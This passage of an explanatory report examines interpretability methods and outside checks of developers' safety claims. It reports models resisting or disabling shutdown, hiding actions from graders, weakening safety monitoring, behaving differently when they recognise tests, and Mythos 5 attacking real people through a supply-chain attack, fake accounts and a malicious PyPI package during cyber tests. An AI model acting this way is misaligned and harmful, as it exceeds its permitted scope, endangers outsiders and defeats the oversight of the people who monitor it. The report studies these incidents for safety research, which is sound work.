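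Some evidence favours white-box access. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game in which players with only black-box access could not identify deliberately underperforming models. In another study they cite, an agent that compared activations before and after fine-tuning inferred the subject of the training data significantly more accurately than agents that relied on prompting. So the ranking in AuditBench may not hold for every kind of hidden behaviour.

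### What a successful probe shows

Probes do well in these comparisons. A linear probe uses activations the model has already computed, so running it on every request adds almost no computation. Smith and colleagues expected that developers could use probes to monitor frontier models with little extra computation, and Nanda's team lists preventing misuse as one application of probes.

Even a probe with a high AUC can flag mostly harmless requests, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 in a million requests are harmful, and a probe catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. The probe could still be useful if a slower, more accurate check, such as a language model that reads the conversation, then examines only the flagged 1%.

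None of this explains why a model gave a particular answer. Smith and colleagues deliberately labelled a prompt as harmful whether or not the model refused it, so their probe can succeed even when the user's aim had no effect on the model's answer. A company can reasonably use the probe to flag harmful prompts, but the probe doesn't provide evidence of what caused any one decision.

Simple black-box methods can also find causes. Nanda's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When the team changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This is an intervention, so it is better evidence of a cause than the chain of thought alone. It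 traces the behaviour to the instructions but doesn't show which parts of the network processed them. In a follow-up by another group, some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt, so the explanation may not cover every model.

### What should interpretability aim for?

Nanda's team concluded from results like these that they should stop aiming for a complete account of how a network works. They now start from a goal such as detecting deception in future models, choose a measurable proxy task on a current model, and try the simplest methods first. They spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations, and say they learned much less from this than from testing SAEs on tasks. They also no longer think white-box methods are inherently more rigorous.

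They still see SAEs as a powerful way to discover things nobody had thought to look for. This fits the evidence above, where features exposed faults in datasets but made poor detectors. The negative results can prove only so much, because tests with a known target barely measure unexpected discoveries. Chris Potts, who helped create AxBench, wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that interpretability's number of success stories was rising fast, even though many people dismissed the field.

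A weakness of the pragmatic approach is that a method can do well on a stand-in task and still fail at the real goal. The team's example is a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but fail against a model that deceives strategically. The team recommend checking regularly for such gaps, but nobody can test directly for gaps that will appear only in future models.

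In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also from December 2025, Leo Gao defends the older goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. Gao argues that this would make it much easier to find out what is going on when something fails, and points to progress towards simpler circuits that meet strict tests of faithfulness. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* adds that researchers can measure everything in a network and repeat experiments without limit, which biologists cannot do. It estimates that fewer than 150 people in the world worked on interpretability full-time in 2025, so slow progress may partly reflect how little effort has gone into the field. Goodfire also accepts that success isn't guaranteed. Perfect access to a network makes experiments easier but doesn't remove the problem of identifiability.

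One reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that demanding a near-term benefit steers people away from major discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be used for. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. The examples of Newton and Darwin are weak evidence because they leave out everyone whose curiosity led nowhere. But the objection does point to a limit of task results, which can't show whether unfinished research is on the right track. If an explanation becomes useful for safety only when it is nearly complete, a half-finished one will lose to simple baselines whether the research is on the right track or not.

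Some people make the stronger claim that understanding a model's internals is the only realistic way to make safeguards highly reliable. They reason that a deceptive model could produce harmless-looking text much more easily than it could disguise its computation. Nanda once accepted this argument but now doubts that interpretability, or any other current approach, can make safeguards for superintelligent systems highly reliable. Behavioural tests can't rule out a hidden trigger, but that doesn't mean interpretability can. If researchers had correctly explained 99% of a model's million features, the trigger could still be in the remaining 10,000.

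Researchers could respond by deleting everything they had not explained, which would remove the trigger without anyone having to find it. This would work only if the remaining model still performed well and the explanations of its parts were accurate. Nanda's team describe networks as having some clear structure along with a long tail of messy rules that also matter for performance. If they are right, the deletion would hurt performance. A reader of *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* raised the related problem that a capable model contains far more detail than any person could hold in mind.

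A more modest case for interpretability is that, even without complete understanding, it could catch dangerous models that behavioural tests miss. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of dangerous models and an internal check misses 40%. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%, so the internal check is worth adding even though it is the worse method. If it fails on every model that the behavioural tests miss, it adds nothing. The comparisons above mostly score each method separately, so they don't show how much the methods' mistakes overlap. In the AuditBench case where SAEs helped most, two black-box tools found the behaviour in nearly every run, so the SAE would have added little.

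The two camps disagree more about where to direct effort than about evidence. Nanda's team say they would welcome a complex method from ambitious research if it verifiably worked on an important task, and they want some researchers to keep pursuing full understanding. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that each side has identified something important and missed something else. It agrees with the pragmatic side that research has to be tied to real behaviour and data.

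## Do outside assessments bear out what developers say?

In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Anthropic has not reached that goal, though about a year remains if the deadline is the end of 2027. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment this severe. Anthropic's researchers later read the activations of one of these models, Claude Mythos 5, but regarded the results as inconclusive on their own.

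Google DeepMind and OpenAI have been more modest. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind no longer aims to explain completely how networks work. In November 2025, OpenAI presented small models that it had trained with most of their weights at zero, which makes circuits easier to find. It called this an early step and acknowledged that large parts of even these models remained unexplained. Amodei's goal is easier to check because it has a date, but "reliably" and "most" would still need to be defined with numbers.

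### Internal evidence in system cards and risk reports

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its abilities, tests and risks. Some of Anthropic's recent cards include evidence from inside the model.

In the experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), subtracting an internal direction associated with being tested led to misaligned behaviour. This supported the conclusion that the model's record of good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic did not consider this behaviour malicious.

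The alignment assessment in the card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) begins with what Anthropic calls "rare, highly-capable reckless actions". The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* summarises the internal evidence. Features related to concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active while the model did things it was not allowed to do. In one training episode, the readings suggested that the model was working out how to hide its actions from the grader, but it wrote nothing about this in its scratchpad. The tools also detected unspoken suspicion of being tested in about 29% of transcripts.

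These readings supported the conclusion that the model's written reasoning can leave out something important. Anthropic reached a milder overall verdict, calling the final model "greatly improved", though not completely free of reckless or deceptive behaviour. Nearly all the severe incidents had involved earlier internal versions.

Active features are not enough to justify the title of Transformer's article. Like the deception features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a "concealment" feature might respond only to the topic of concealment. The features' activity would be stronger evidence if suppressing them made the model stop hiding its actions.

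The card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 in behavioural tests. Anthropic did not use the models' activations for this comparison.

Risk reports contain a broader conclusion about whether a model is safe enough to use. In its alignment risk update for Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the model had no unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk. Three days after publication, the company narrowed some of the wording. It clarified, for example, that its testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system, and that certain passages covered only risks from failures like those already seen in Mythos Preview.

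### What outside reviewers had to go on

Most outside commentary on such documents takes the developer's account of the activations as given. The Institute for Security and Technology matched the card's findings to its own list of warning signs, which helps readers interpret them but doesn't test them. Safety scorecards, such as the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, grade companies largely on public documents and survey answers.

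Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the reliability of the April risk update. Anthropic had argued that its assessment would probably have detected a coherently misaligned Mythos Preview. Redwood Research also argues that current assessments aren't critical, because models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. That argument would hold even if the assessment were unreliable, so it doesn't support the assessment.

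In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi commented on the company's next risk report, from August 2026. One problem he lists is that training had exposed chains of thought to grading pressure "quite a lot". If a grader sees a model's reasoning, training can reward reasoning that looks good, whether or not it is honest. That reasoning is then weaker evidence of why the model behaved as it did.

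The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran its own tests of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 and found that neither spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. However, Mythos Preview continued sabotage already under way about twice as often as Opus 4.6. The institute couldn't rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognised a test. Anthropic's readings of a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested bear directly on this question, but the institute would need the model's activations to check them.

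### The attack of July 2026

In July 2026, UK AISI ran a capture-the-flag challenge 122 times with several models. In each run, a model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left internet access on and turned off the safeguards against cyberattacks. In 10 runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

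In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that the target might install. It submitted the code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, a real person with no connection to the test, to approve it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that the attack caused no real-world harm.

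The model had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In August, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the institute's researchers were not yet sure when the model had understood that its actions were real. The institute and Anthropic shared findings while they investigated, and each published an investigation on 23 October. A small number of researchers at both organisations could read the unredacted transcripts.

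### What the institute could establish

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether the model attacked because it took the maintainer to be simulated. They used the following procedure:

1. Stop the transcript just before Mythos 5 submits the malicious code, and condense it into a summary. Models on long tasks routinely continue from such summaries.
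2. Replace misleading words such as "persona", and add up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer is a real person outside the exercise and that the internet is real.
3. Let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another program invents the responses to its commands, so nothing reaches the internet.
4. Separately, ask the model whether the attack would harm a real person.

With about four added statements, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and outside the exercise. But it continued the attack as often as before, including in all 25 runs with 16 statements. The attacks fell, to 3 of 25 runs, only when the researchers added a section telling it not to attack.

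If the model had attacked because it thought the maintainer was simulated, evidence that the maintainer was real should have reduced the attacks. The replays provide good interventional evidence that the stated reason did not keep the attack going. They are weaker evidence about why the attack began, because they start after the model had prepared it.

Five of the six other models in the main comparison also sometimes attacked when their answers acknowledged harm to real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, including Mythos 5, showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

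The researchers also searched the models' arguments that the maintainer was simulated for 15 kinds they considered invalid. For example, Mythos 5 often cited the project's file of instructions for Claude, but many human programmers keep such a file because they use Claude as a coding assistant. All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and less capable Claude models used them less than Mythos 5 did. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore think that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", probably to complete its task.

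This part depends more on judgement. The researchers built their list from arguments they had already seen, and Claude Opus 5, one of the models in the study, classified the responses. The reasoning and answers also came from the model being studied, so it is unclear how anyone could verify them. The researchers did not read activations in any of the main experiments.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models whose conclusions helped them finish tasks, whether or not those conclusions were true. They call their evidence relatively indirect because they lacked information about the training.

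### What Anthropic could add

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs that contained unsanctioned actions and examines the supply-chain attack in detail. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, describes the assessment's findings as severe overreach and dishonesty. The transcript alone shows that the fake accounts were deceptive. Whether the model also misrepresented its own assessment of the maintainer depends on its internal state, which a developer is better placed to examine.

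Anthropic's September assessment shows how much that advantage matters in practice. It covers other incidents, but one involved the same model and a similar attack. An outside partner built a test and told Mythos 5 it had no internet access, but a configuration error left the connection open. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its chain of thought, the model repeatedly described the internet as simulated.

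Anthropic used two tools to read the model's activations. The template lens, or T-lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a particular word in ordinary text. The other, a natural language autoencoder, describes activations in sentences.

| Reading | Result |
|---|---|
| T-lens: words of doubt, such as "perhaps", while the model wrote that its environment was simulated | 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text |
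| Autoencoder: signs that the environment was real, at actions where the model called it simulated | 44 of 234 actions (19%) |
| Autoencoder: repeated signs of rationalisation in answers that denied harm | 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) |

Anthropic concluded that these readings weakly suggest a mismatch between the model's statements and its internal state, but even this is uncertain. When Anthropic's researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. The verbaliser also began as a copy of Mythos 5, so it might have recognised a real website from the information in the activation, even if Mythos 5 was not treating the website as real at that moment. It would be useful to check how often the verbaliser describes a simulated internet as real.

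Anthropic also offers an innocent explanation for the third result. In those answers, the model was arguing that its environment was simulated, and it would probably have continued the task afterwards. A description such as "building a justification for continuing" might therefore only summarise the text. Anthropic's researchers also checked answers in which another model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. They found no reliable signs of rationalisation, which makes it less likely that such signs appear whatever the model writes.

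Replays again gave the most useful results. When the researchers added signs that the internet was real, the share of replays in which Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88% at one key point, but the share in which it took unsanctioned actions stayed at about 45%. The institute found the same pattern in a different incident, where evidence changed what the model wrote but not what it did.

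A blunt statement that a particular system was on the public internet made Mythos 5 stop using its original route in every replay, though in 22% the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. This may help explain why the institute's 16 statements, which were scattered through a long summary, had so little effect.

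Anthropic also searched its training records, which the institute could not do. It found biased reasoning in some training runs, but the rate did not rise during training. That counts against the simplest version of the institute's suspicion, that training directly rewarded such reasoning. Anthropic found no definitive root cause.

Even with all this access, Anthropic's researchers wrote that in practice they trusted the chain of thought and the model's answers most, because people have more experience interpreting them. They were less certain about replays and activation readings. In September, the company also withdrew its July statement that Claude appeared to attack real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

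OpenAI has had similar difficulty. It said in October 2026 that it had no satisfying explanation for two cases in which its agents weakened its safety monitoring.

### Why newer models behaved better

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both October investigations found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model tested, but differed on whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

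Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, Opus 4.8 in 8%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, while Opus 5.5 never did. But the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its chains of thought. The researchers therefore couldn't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

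These figures also narrow the system card's claim that Mythos 5 behaved about as well as Opus 4.8. They don't refute it, because the card covered a wider range of behaviour, and Opus 4.8 might have attacked more often if it hadn't run out of space before the planned end of most runs.

Anthropic's own simulation, based on the PyPI incident, produced less favorable results for its newer models. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic thinks new training environments probably explain the decline in biased reasoning. It has some evidence for this, since adding such environments reduced biased reasoning in a separate test.

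Activations could help settle this disagreement. Researchers could find the direction in a newer model that is associated with being tested and subtract it, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, then rerun the institute's challenges. If the attacks returned, recognition of the test would be the likelier explanation, provided that subtracting the direction didn't encourage attacks for some other reason. An outside evaluator can't run this experiment without access to the model's activations.

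### Who can look inside

That restriction makes most comparisons between developers and outsiders uneven. Researchers usually need a model's weights to read or change its activations, so outsiders test open-weight models. The outside replications of circuit tracing and of the workspace results used open models, as did AxBench. Results on these models don't confirm or refute claims about Claude. Model size alone may make a difference, as it may have with rhyme planning.

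The institute had unusually good access to Mythos 5 by these standards. Its researchers could read the full chain of thought, which developers often show only in summary, and could run the model without its cyber safeguards. Anthropic has also signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, to investigate the four incidents in its September assessment. METR can see transcripts from a longer period and question employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. Anthropic describes the access as wide-ranging, but as examples it mentions only transcripts and staff, not activations. The institute is also sharing its transcripts with METR.

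Access depends heavily on the developer's consent. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had, for the first time, released a model without sending it to the institute. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* adds that Anthropic had paused some external cyber evaluations after the July incident. The institute included Mythos 5.1 in its October study, after the model's release.

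The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) goes further on paper. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories must give the teams that evaluate their most capable models adequate access, including access to activations and gradients "as appropriate", which leaves developers a good deal of room to decide who sees them. Signatories must also appoint independent external evaluators, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified. After release, they must offer outside evaluators the most capable version of the model, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards, but this list does not include activations.

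### Claims and checks

Some of the strongest criticism has come from the developers themselves, who can test a claim on the model it concerns. Google DeepMind reported negative results with SAEs, and Anthropic gave a low estimate of how often its attribution graphs provide satisfying insight. These admissions are credible because they go against the companies' interests, but they don't replace independent checks of the claims that developers still make.

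In the table, "narrowed" means that a weaker form of the claim survived, and "unchecked" means that no independent measurement has tested it.

| Claim | Who checked it | On which model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution graphs reveal steps behind an answer (Anthropic, 2025) | Goodfire, EleutherAI and others | Small open models | Many findings confirmed there; unchecked on Claude 3.5 Haiku |
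| Models hold unspoken intermediate steps in a workspace (Anthropic, 2026) | A team working with Anthropic's invited reviewer | Qwen 3.6 27B | Confirmed for several results, narrowed for some questions |
| SAE probes detect harmful requests better in unfamiliar prompts (Google DeepMind's hypothesis) | The same Google DeepMind team | Gemma 2 9B | Refuted |
| About 90% of neuron "poles" have one main function (Cammarata of Goodfire, 2026) | Nobody has independently tested the labels | Qwen3-32B | Unchecked |
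| Mythos Preview has no unknown propensities that increase risk (Anthropic, April 2026) | Redwood Research examined the argument | Mythos Preview | Unchecked |
| Mythos 5 behaves about as well as Opus 4.8 (Anthropic, June 2026) | Järviniemi and colleagues | Both models | Narrowed |
| Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated (Anthropic, July 2026) | Anthropic; the institute tested the same idea in its own incident | Mythos 5 and two other Claude models | Narrowed; Anthropic withdrew the strong form |
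| Mythos 5's statements may not match its internal state (Anthropic, September 2026) | No outside reading of the activations | Mythos 5 | Unchecked |
| New training made later Claude models behave better (Anthropic, September 2026) | Järviniemi and colleagues | Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 | Improvement confirmed in simulation; cause unresolved |
| Interpretability will reliably detect most model problems by 2027 (Amodei, 2025) | Anthropic's incident assessment bears on it | Mythos 5 | Not achieved by late 2026 |
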